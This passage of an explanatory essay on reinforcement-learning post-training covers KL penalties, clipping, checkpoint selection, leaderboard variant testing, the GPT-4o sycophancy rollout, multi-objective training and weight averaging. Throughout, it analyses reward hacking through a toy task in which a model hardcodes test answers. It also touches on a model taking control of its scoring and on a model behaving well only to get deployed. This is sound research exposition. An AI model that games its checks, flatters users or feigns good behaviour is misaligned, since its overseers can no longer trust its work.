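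*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for resets. It constructs a task on which the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Basic policy gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward rises, and takes exponentially long to recover. A penalty tied to the original model doesn't help, because $\beta$ must be roughly as small as $\epsilon$ to permit a policy within $\epsilon$ of the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost vanished. With resets, developers can use a strong penalty in every round and still reach the global optimum. This guarantee covers simplified models with fixed features, not full neural networks.

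Developers had no settled practice in 2026. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek alongside ProRL as an example of training with resets, and show that the methods behind the Kimi models have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with settings close to those of its earlier work. It then replaced the final mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match its teachers' probabilities for them. This pulls the final model towards its teachers rather than towards its own starting point.

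*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty that compares the trained model with the original only on answers that the checker marks correct. This penalty applies when the model changes the mix of ways it succeeds, but not when it only succeeds more often. If an exploit also passes the check, the penalty discourages the model from using it for a larger share of its successes.

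### What restrains a model without a penalty

Most of the methods that dropped the KL term kept some form of *clipping*. Developers often use one batch of rollouts for several updates, and clipping limits how much the model learns from that batch. For each token, GRPO and its predecessor PPO maximize

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is now the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $A$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout scored than others on the same task. Once the probability of a token from a good rollout has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, that token has no further influence on the updates from that batch.

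With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at 50 per cent can rise to about 60 per cent, while a token at 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent. The cap is approximate because updates from other tokens change the same weights. It holds back rare but useful steps. MiniMax found that words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, stopped contributing to training after the first of 16 rounds of updates on a batch. It switched to a method that limits the size of each token's contribution but never discards it. Mistral raised the upper limit to between 0.26 and 0.28, and NVIDIA raised it to 0.4.

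Clipping limits how fast the model changes with each batch, but not how far it can move over a whole run. At 1.2-fold growth per batch, a token's probability takes 22 batches to rise from 1 per cent to over 50 per cent, and at NVIDIA's setting it takes 12. A run like R1-Zero's has thousands of steps. If a developer makes only one update per batch from fresh rollouts, $\rho$ is always 1 when the update is calculated, so clipping has no effect.

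A less obvious restraint is that the model learns from its own samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term. The models trained with RL improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas those trained with supervised fine-tuning did similarly well on the new task only by losing old abilities. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, and RL moved the models much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

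To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own answers and two from answers written elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from failures. The outcome depended on where the answers came from, not on whether the method learned from failures.

They also proved, under idealized conditions, that policy gradient training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy closest to the original model. This policy is the original model restricted to its successful answers, and it is also the limit of the penalized objective's optimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. If the original model passes a fraction $s$ of the time, the policy's distance from it is $\ln(1/s)$, or 2.3 nats when $s$ is 10 per cent. The proof treats each step as an exact projection. Ordinary gradient steps on a softmax policy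 favour successful answers that are already more common, so real training can drift from this target.

The experiments did not include very large models or methods that, like MiniMax's, reuse old rollouts heavily. Remarks in *DAPO* and *Magistral* about how far their models moved suggest that long reasoning runs don't keep a model close to the original in absolute terms. RL may still move a model less than supervised training on someone else's answers would.

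The successful policy closest to the original model is not necessarily honest. In the first toy coding task, if the model can learn to avoid the bugs in its general functions, the closest policy that always passes hardcodes in about 1.2 per cent of attempts, up from 1 per cent at the start. If the model can't learn to fix the bugs, it can always pass only by always hardcoding.

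## How is the released checkpoint chosen, and is choosing one itself optimization?

By the end of a project, developers usually have many candidate models. Some are checkpoints from a single run, and others come from runs with different data, rewards or random seeds. Developers score them on tests kept out of training, have people try the most promising ones, and release one. If this choice is itself optimization, it could undo part of the effect of stopping early.

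### How developers choose

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Staff tested many small changes to the training process separately and combined the useful ones into a single candidate. They ran automated tests of its mathematics, coding, chat and personality, checked its safety, and had experienced colleagues talk to it. If it still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how much they used it.

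Anthropic also tests snapshots from various points in training, some of them without safety training, as well as the final release candidate, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A release does not depend on a single score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, after tests with mixed results. The new model beat its predecessor on most capability tests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, according to their *System Card* (2026).

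Small developers often describe the final choice in more detail. *Paritok-4B* (2026) presents a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints. Step 2,200 had better published scores, but they released step 2,000, the only checkpoint that passed all four tests on real traffic. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers fixed a selection rule in advance and then found that no checkpoint satisfied it. Choosing among the checkpoints couldn't produce one that did, so they waived one identity check and released step 700, which still fails that check.

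Developers can also select a checkpoint partway through training. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes an evaluation meant to identify the fine-tuned checkpoint with the most potential to improve. RL then starts from that checkpoint.

### The dispute about early stopping

In 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, made a version of the selection argument in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, concluding that we should expect sophisticated AIs to show something like reward hacking. Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that this describes only what happens inside a run, and that the programmers who design the run will try to prevent training from finding the highest-reward policy.

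Chan asked how developers would decide when to stop a run heading towards reward hacking. Presumably they would stop when a second proxy reward was high, and the process as a whole would then select for the sum of the two proxies. Chan also doubted that developers would always have a second proxy, since they might train and evaluate on the same one.

Turner replied that stopping and training are different mechanisms. No gradient flows from the stopping criterion into the weights, so training doesn't reinforce computations for raising the criterion's value. Turner added that choosing among 12 runs with different random seeds provides less than four bits of selection, which seemed far too little to count as selecting for the sum.

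We can test the point about gradients on the three-option coding model. Suppose the developers have a perfect second test that scores the general function 1 and everything else 0. They can use it to decide when to stop training, or they can add it to the reward.

| Use of the second test | Useless code | General function | Hardcoded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used, training to the limit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
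| Used to stop at the best moment | 1.4% | 93.1% | 5.5% |
| Added to the reward, same training time | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.03% |

Hardcoding starts at 1 per cent and becomes more common throughout the original run, so no stopping time can bring it below 1 per cent. Adding the test to the reward makes hardcoding rarer from the beginning. Turner is right that these are different processes, because a stopping rule picks a point on the path set by the training reward, whereas a new reward changes that path.

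Even so, the stopping point determines whether this model nearly always writes a general function or never does. The choice can matter this much because the training reward had already made the general function common.

Chan's remark about using a single proxy also applies to some real projects. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, chose the checkpoint with the highest training reward, measured on new questions, and broke ties in favor of the later step. Using new questions can reveal that a model has merely memorized the training questions, but it doesn't protect against reward hacking, because an answer that exploits the judge scores high on both sets of questions.

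### How much selection is in one choice?

Picking one of $k$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 k$ bits of information, or 3.6 bits for 12 runs, which limits what the choice can do. If a fraction $q$ of runs would produce some trait, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs has it is at most $kq$. Choosing among 12 runs therefore can't make any trait more than 12 times as likely, and a trait that appears in one run in a million will still almost never appear in the released model. Turner compared people who overlook this limit to a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not biology, and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because armed wolves would be fitter.

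Traits that vary a lot between runs are easier to select for. If the candidates' scores are normally distributed, the best of $k$ exceeds the average by the following amount.

| Candidates | Bits, at most | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.63 |
| 27 | 4.8 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |

If runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of one percentage point on a test, choosing the best of 12 gains 1.6 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 only doubles that gain. Runs with different rewards or data may differ much more, so choosing among the same number of candidates can produce a larger change.

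These gains are in the measured score, which includes luck. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much of the gain is real, using 75 finished fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. They then chose the most accurate checkpoint using half of the test questions. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the run's last checkpoint on those questions and 0.05 points higher on the other half.

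Across 60 mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint with about 300 separate validation questions gained an average of 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one. Using more validation questions improved the choice by accuracy, so the measurements contained some information, but too little to show a gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

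Those were short supervised runs on small datasets. Selection matters more when a run goes badly wrong towards the end. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) tests ways of training simulated robots to do housework. With one method, runs on closing a dishwasher averaged 97.0 per cent success at their best checkpoints but 27.2 per cent over their last five. Across nine tasks, the gap between the best of about 20 checkpoints and the average of the last five ranged from 5.5 to 13.6 points, depending on the method. That gap reflects both luck and real decline.

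*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on RL with verifiable rewards don't say how they chose which checkpoint to report. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a single score comes from the end of the run or from the checkpoint that happened to score highest. The paper's own main comparisons held up under three different selection rules, but some differences of less than a point reversed.

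### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants. The researchers counted 27 variants tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025, or 43 for Meta if the leaderboard for models that process images is included. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

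Meta ran its tests just before it released Llama 4, and one of its models then debuted in second place. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says that users were puzzled because the model didn't seem that good. Meta may have entered a version tuned for conversation that differed slightly from the one it released to the public.

To see how much a company could gain by submitting several variants, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model and two different versions of a larger model. The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The two versions of the larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Based on the published uncertainty ranges, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard deviations, which suggests ordinary luck. The 38-point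 gap is about 2.2 standard deviations, so voters probably did prefer one version of the larger model.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing multiple variants. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though a summary box reports about 100 points from testing 10. Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

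Luck alone would produce a figure close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points due to chance, and the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be 14 points too high on average. New votes remove that error but leave real differences between variants, which Arena considers a benefit because they let companies use the leaderboard to find their best model.

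Arena first defended itself by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. Arena later said that any developer may test several variants. When more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

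Private testing also gives a company data to train on, and training can have a much larger effect than choosing among models. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed training budget and raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 per cent. The win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts resemble the leaderboard's, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, a gain of about 200 points on a scale like the leaderboard's. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human judges, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard. The gain is therefore only loosely comparable with the 38-point gap, but it fits Turner's view that gradients have a far larger effect than a choice among finished models.

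### When the results shape the next run

The ceiling on a single choice matters much less when developers choose repeatedly. Suppose they make 12 variants, keep the best, make 12 new variants of it, and so on for 20 rounds. If each round inherits the winner's real advantages and produces as much new variation as the last, the total gain is about 33 standard deviations. Choosing once from 240 variants gains only 2.8. Selection can multiply a trait's probability by at most 12 in one round, but by up to $12^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{21}$, over 20 rounds. Noisy scores make the real gain smaller, because any part of the winner's score that came from luck isn't inherited.

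Developers can also change the data or the reward to correct a fault that an evaluation reveals, rather than wait for a better variant to turn up by chance. In the toy coding task, they could test the function on new inputs, so that hardcoding would stop earning reward even if all 12 runs had learned to do it. The evaluation then affects the gradients, because a person has used its result to rewrite the reward. Turner's objection to treating a stopping rule as training doesn't apply here.

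Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, early versions sometimes agreed to help plan terrorist attacks when given certain instructions. Anthropic said that multiple rounds of training improvements had largely resolved this and other problems. Developers can also correct problems when training a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with most of them by changing the instructions its chat application gives the model, and said it was working on them in training for future releases.

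The more often developers use an evaluation this way, the less independent it becomes. As a precaution, they can keep some tests out of these decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives results for both kinds of test. During the RL stage of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score on IFEval, which the team used in development, rose from 75.9 to 88.2. The score on IFBench, an unseen test of the same skill, rose from 28.3 to 41.6, so the model had evidently learned more than how to pass IFEval.

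Chan's claim becomes much more plausible over many rounds, because developers select for whatever they measure. But the combined target keeps changing as they discover flaws and add tests. Developers don't directly correct faults that the tests never reveal, and a model that behaves well only in order to be deployed could pass every test. To make a limit argument about this larger process, one would have to predict what developers will notice as well as what the reward favours.

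### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong in both training and selection. The company had prepared several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The new reward probably contributed, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

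The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions, but released it because users had responded well.

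The A/B test was a poor check on this reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so an answer that flattered the user could do well in both. In Chan's terms, the two proxies shared a flaw. Choosing between launching the update and keeping the old model was at most one bit of selection, but it determined which model hundreds of millions of people used.

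OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it would test for sycophancy before launches, let some users try updates early, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good.

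## What happens when a model is trained for several goals or averaged from several models?

The sycophantic GPT-4o came from training that combined several rewards, one of which weakened the effect of another. Most released models are similar compromises, because developers want answers that are correct, helpful, safe, well written and of reasonable length. A model that scored as high as possible on one of these goals would usually do worse on another.

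### The Pareto frontier

A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other model the developers could have trained does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

| Version | Correctness | Brevity | Weight on correctness at which it has the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | above 0.8 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 0.43 to 0.8 |
| C | 60 | 65 | none |
| D | 40 | 90 | below 0.43 |
| E | 70 | 50 | none |

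E is not on the frontier, because B beats it on both goals. The other four are. Developers usually give each reward a weight and add them up, and the weight then determines which version wins. No weight selects C, because it lies below the straight line between B and D. As *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) explains, weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier only if the frontier is convex, meaning that it has no dents like this one. (Sending half the users to B and half to D would average 60 and 75, which beats C, but a single network may not be able to reproduce that mixture.)

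*DVAO* (2026) traces such a frontier for a 4-billion-parameter model learning mathematics by varying the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 and putting the rest on brevity. Fixed-weight methods gave erratic results; one stopped improving early and another was unstable. Brevity is easier to learn than mathematics and can overwhelm the accuracy signal, so the chosen weights on the two goals don't reliably predict their balance in the finished model.

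Developers also train for different goals in stages. *Olmo 3* describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then RL. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral ran RL first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, then on general chat and instruction following. In the second stage, a judge model scored each answer by the fraction of a checklist it satisfied. Scores in the technical subjects held steady or sometimes rose during that stage. But nothing in a stage's objective protects abilities that its reward doesn't measure, so a second stage run to its optimization limit could undo much of the first.

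### InstructGPT's mixed objective

OpenAI faced this problem with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RL made GPT-3 better at following instructions but worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an *alignment tax*, and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer capable but unaligned models. Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining updates into RL, so that training maximized

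$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{RL}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model from which RL started and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pretraining term.

The mixture reduced the performance losses on every dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Human raters liked its answers about as much as those of the version without the mixture. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising $\beta$ instead, but this greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to the customer prompts in the RL stage, while the pretraining term covers text of all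 kinds.

The reward $r$ was itself a compromise between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### Averaging weights

Goals can also be combined after training. Developers make several copies of one model, fine-tune each copy with different data, settings or rewards, and then average the copies' weights number by number. For two copies,

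$$\bar\theta = \frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}$$

The result is one network of the original size.

Averaging the weights of networks trained separately from scratch usually destroys what they have learned. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives $x$, the other receives $-x$, and the network adds their outputs, it computes $|x|$. Swapping the units gives a second network that computes the same function. In the average of the two networks, both units multiply $x$ by zero, so the output is always zero.

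Copies of one pretrained model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes them only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly the same role. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model of images and text, twice from the same starting point and measured the error across the plane through the original model and the two fine-tuned copies. All three lay in one low-error basin, and the lowest error was often between the two copies. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, note that the copies must share their pretraining, not just a random starting point.

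Averaging outputs, unlike averaging weights, requires running every model on every question, so ten models take ten times as much computation as one. The two methods give nearly the same result when the models' weights are close together. If a model had a single weight $\theta$ and its output were $\theta^2$, models with weights 1 and 3 would have an average output of 5, while a model with the averaged weight would output 4. For weights of 1.9 and 2.1, the figures are 4.01 and 4.

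Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and compared several ways of using these models. One was a *greedy soup*, which adds models to an average one at a time, starting with the best, and keeps each only if accuracy on separate validation images doesn't fall.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five sets of unusual images |
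|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all weights | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Average of outputs | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The average of all 72 models did worse on ImageNet than the best single model. Runs with high learning rates can end up in a different basin, and the greedy method leaves such models out. On the unusual images, all the averages scored about three points higher than the best single model.

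Language-model developers soon adopted the method. In 2024, Meta averaged models from runs with different data and settings for Llama 3, and Google did something similar for Gemma 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that averaging three checkpoints, trained on the same data in different orders, matched or beat the best of the three for all six data mixes tested. In *Trajectory Soup* (2026), averaging selected checkpoints from several separate runs beat averaging checkpoints from a single run, even when both used the same amount of computation.

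### An average that is best for nothing

Those copies all had the same goal, so averaging mainly cancelled noise. It works less reliably when the copies have different goals. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and there are two rewards:

$$R_1 = -(\theta-1)^2 \qquad\qquad R_2 = -4(\theta+1)^2$$

| $\theta$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the best for $R_1$ | 0 | −16 | −16 |
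| 0, the average of the two specialists | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| −0.6, the best for the sum | −2.56 | −0.64 | −3.2 |
| −1, the best for $R_2$ | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The sum is highest at −0.6, where its slope, $-2(\theta-1)-8(\theta+1)$, is zero. The averaged model, at 0, is not optimal for either reward or for their sum, and it does worse on the sum than the second specialist alone. An equal average gives both specialists the same weight, even though the second reward falls off four times as steeply. Zero would be the best value only if the first reward were weighted four times as heavily as the second.

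Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proved that for rewards of this simple shape, some weighted average of the specialists always maximizes the combined reward. Here, 20 per cent of the first specialist and 80 per cent of the second gives −0.6. With more weights, a single percentage may not be enough. Add a second weight $\phi$, and reverse the steepness:

$$R_1 = -(\theta-1)^2 - 4(\phi-1)^2 \qquad\qquad R_2 = -4(\theta+1)^2 - (\phi+1)^2$$

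The equal average has $\theta = \phi = 0$, and both rewards are −5. Moving to $\theta = -0.6$ and $\phi = 0.6$ raises both to −3.2, so the average is not on the Pareto frontier.

Real models did better than this example might suggest. Rame and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize news, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy, and then averaged the two resulting models in varying proportions. The averages traced almost the same frontier as models trained separately on each weighted sum of the rewards, but needed only two training runs. They left an area of 0.367 uncovered, compared with 0.340 for the separate runs. On Reddit posts, the averages left slightly less uncovered than the separate runs, 1.176 compared with 1.186. Averaging did worse when the rewards conflicted strongly, for example when one reward for an image generator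 was inversely correlated with image quality.

### Averaging reward models and policies

In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues applied averaging to the proxy reward. They fine-tuned several reward models on the same comparisons, in different orders and with slightly different settings, and averaged their weights. A language model, rather than people, had labelled the comparisons. A summarization model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4 per cent of comparisons. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, also delayed overoptimization. They argue that this happens because some of the labels are wrong and each run memorizes the mistakes differently, so averaging the weights weakens whatever the runs don't share. Averaging the reward models' outputs did not have this effect.

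Averaging reward models does not remove a flaw they all share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three methods meant to resist reward hacking, including WARM, which averages reward models. All of the resulting reward models scored biased answers above unbiased ones. Bias grew during RL with each of them, and much faster with WARM than with the other two.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) averaged policies at three points in training. First, they used a running average of the policy as the reference for the KL penalty. They then merged two policies from independent RL runs. Finally, they moved only 30 per cent of the way from the starting model to the merged one, and began the next round from there. In this last step, they deliberately gave up reward to stay closer to the starting model.

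The WARP experiments used Gemma 7B and compared its answers with those of Mixtral, a rival model, on a scale where 0.5 means slightly better. RL with only the moving reference scored 0.07. One full round of WARP scored 0.13, three rounds 0.18 and five rounds 0.17, so the gains stopped after the third round. The third-round model scored 66.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 55.6 for Google's own release of Gemma 7B. The scores on MMLU were closer, at 57.6 and 56.4. Google's release came from a different training process, so averaging may not account for all of the difference.

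### How developers combine specialists

*Command A* (2025) is Cohere's report on a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model, then used supervised fine-tuning to make six specialists from it, one each for code, safety, mathematics, languages, long documents and answering from retrieved text. The team averaged the specialists' parameters, used RL to train six new specialists from the result, and averaged those. They could change the balance between skills without more training by changing how much each specialist counted in the average.

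By leaving out one specialist model at a time, Cohere found that some made others worse when merged. Small differences in formatting were enough to cause this. Cohere therefore gave every specialist some data from the other fields, and concluded that consistency between the specialists mattered more than how well each performed alone. So even the specialists fell short of the best they could do in their own fields. After the second merge, Cohere trained the model further on human preferences until ratings stopped improving, partly to repair faults the merging had introduced.

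How much merging hurts performance depends on how the specialists were trained. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) measured this effect with TIES, a merging method that reduces conflicts between the specialists' changes. Performance on instruction following fell by 28.7 per cent when the specialists came from supervised fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 to 2.6 per cent when they came from RL, depending on the algorithm. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL moves a model less far from its starting point.

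In 2026, many developers instead used on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match each specialist teacher's probabilities on that teacher's subject. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

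Solar Open 2 was trained only to reduce its divergence from its teachers. Motif's developers switched off the automatic grading in this stage so that its rewards could not affect training. Xiaomi's developers, by contrast, could mix rewards for correct results into the distillation of MiMo-V2-Flash.

A student model can perform nearly as well as its teacher, but doesn't always. *Train4Merge* (2026) started from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that succeeded in 17.7 per cent of attempts on MobileWorld, an agent benchmark. A specialist trained with RL reached 23.4 per cent, and a student that learned from it reached 24.2 per cent. The student's lead could easily be chance, since it had only three more successes than the specialist (85 and 82) in about 350 attempts each. A specialist trained with supervised fine-tuning reached 22.8 per cent, but its student reached only 19.7 per cent.

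*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces this training with a calculation when the specialists share a base model. For one linear layer, let $W_i$ be specialist $i$'s weights and $C_i$ the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the inputs $x$ that the layer receives in that specialist. The merged weights that best reproduce every specialist's outputs are

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_i C_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1}$$

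Averaging weights of 1 and −1 in proportion to their mean squared inputs, 1 and 4, gives the correct value of −0.6, while an equal average gives 0. The merged model was close to each specialist and more accurate on average than either. The result depends heavily on the inputs. A few answers that had become stuck in loops made up a large share of the tokens, and the merged model matched its mathematics specialist only after the researchers removed them.

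DeepSeek trained its general model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on data generated by specialist models in reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, and then used thousands of steps of RL, according to the technical report quoted in Willison's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It also trained a variant, Speciale, on reasoning data alone, with a weaker penalty on length. Speciale's rating on Codeforces problems was 2701, against 2386 for the general model, and it scored 96.0 per cent against 93.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition. But DeepSeek (2025) released Speciale without tool use and noted that it needed more tokens. The general model had evidently not reached the limit for reasoning alone, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the length penalty.

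### Is a compromise still the optimum of something?

A compromise between goals can still be the optimum of a combined objective, and limit arguments apply once we identify that objective. This holds for a single run on a weighted sum of rewards, if the run reaches its limit. In theory, it also holds for two stages with KL penalties, if each stage reaches its optimum and the second uses the first's result as its reference model. The final distribution is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2}$, the same as for one run on both rewards.

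Some compromises are optimal only for a less obvious objective than a weighted sum. Version C of the assistant does not maximize any weighted sum of the two rewards, but a team would choose it to maximize the lower of two numbers, brevity and 1.1 times correctness. The equal average in the two-weight example is not optimal for any objective that favours more of each reward, because another model beats it on both.

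One can still call the model optimal by choosing the objective after training. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every output nonzero probability, the reward $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes $\pi$ the optimum of a run with a KL penalty. This also works for a model with random weights, so it doesn't help predict what training will produce.

A limit argument about a model trained on several rewards must therefore include the weights as well as the rewards. In the toy coding task, hardcoded answers earn 1 on the tests and the general function earns 0.8. Suppose a second reward, for readable code, is 0.5 lower for hardcoded answers than for the general function. If the tests have weight $w$ and readability has weight $1-w$, hardcoding earns more total reward only when $0.2w > 0.5(1-w)$, so $w$ must be above about 0.71. At lower values of $w$, unlimited training eliminates hardcoding.

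If the last stage is pure distillation, its limit is a student that matches its teachers, and the rewards affect the student only through what the teachers learned from them. The argument about reward optimization then has to be about the teachers. Each teacher is a specialist trained on a narrower set of rewards than the final model has to serve, so it may be closer to the limit for its own reward than a model trained on everything at once. If a teacher has learned to exploit its reward, the student can learn the exploit by imitation.

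A second reward also gives no protection when it is the same with and without the exploit. If hardcoded answers were as readable as real solutions, they would earn a higher total reward at any positive weight on the tests. A model could also raise every reward at once by working out what each grader rewards or by taking control of the scoring, and this could earn it a higher total whatever the weights were. Mixing objectives therefore weakens predictions about particular exploits more than it weakens the general prediction that enough training produces reward-seeking.

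## Why can reinforcement learning stall before it finds the best strategy?

Policy-gradient training computes each update from rollouts that the model produced. If a strategy appears in none of them, the reward it would have earned has no effect on the weights, however high it is. A run can therefore stop improving far below the highest attainable reward, even when the developers are willing to pay for more training.

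### Strategies that never appear

Suppose a run uses 5 million rollouts. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout should appear about five times, and has only a 0.7 per cent chance of never appearing. If its chance per rollout is instead one in a billion, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that the run never produces it.

Five appearances may not be enough either. If each one multiplies the strategy's probability by $m$, the waits between appearances get shorter, and a strategy that starts at probability $p$ needs roughly

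$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{m}{m-1}$$

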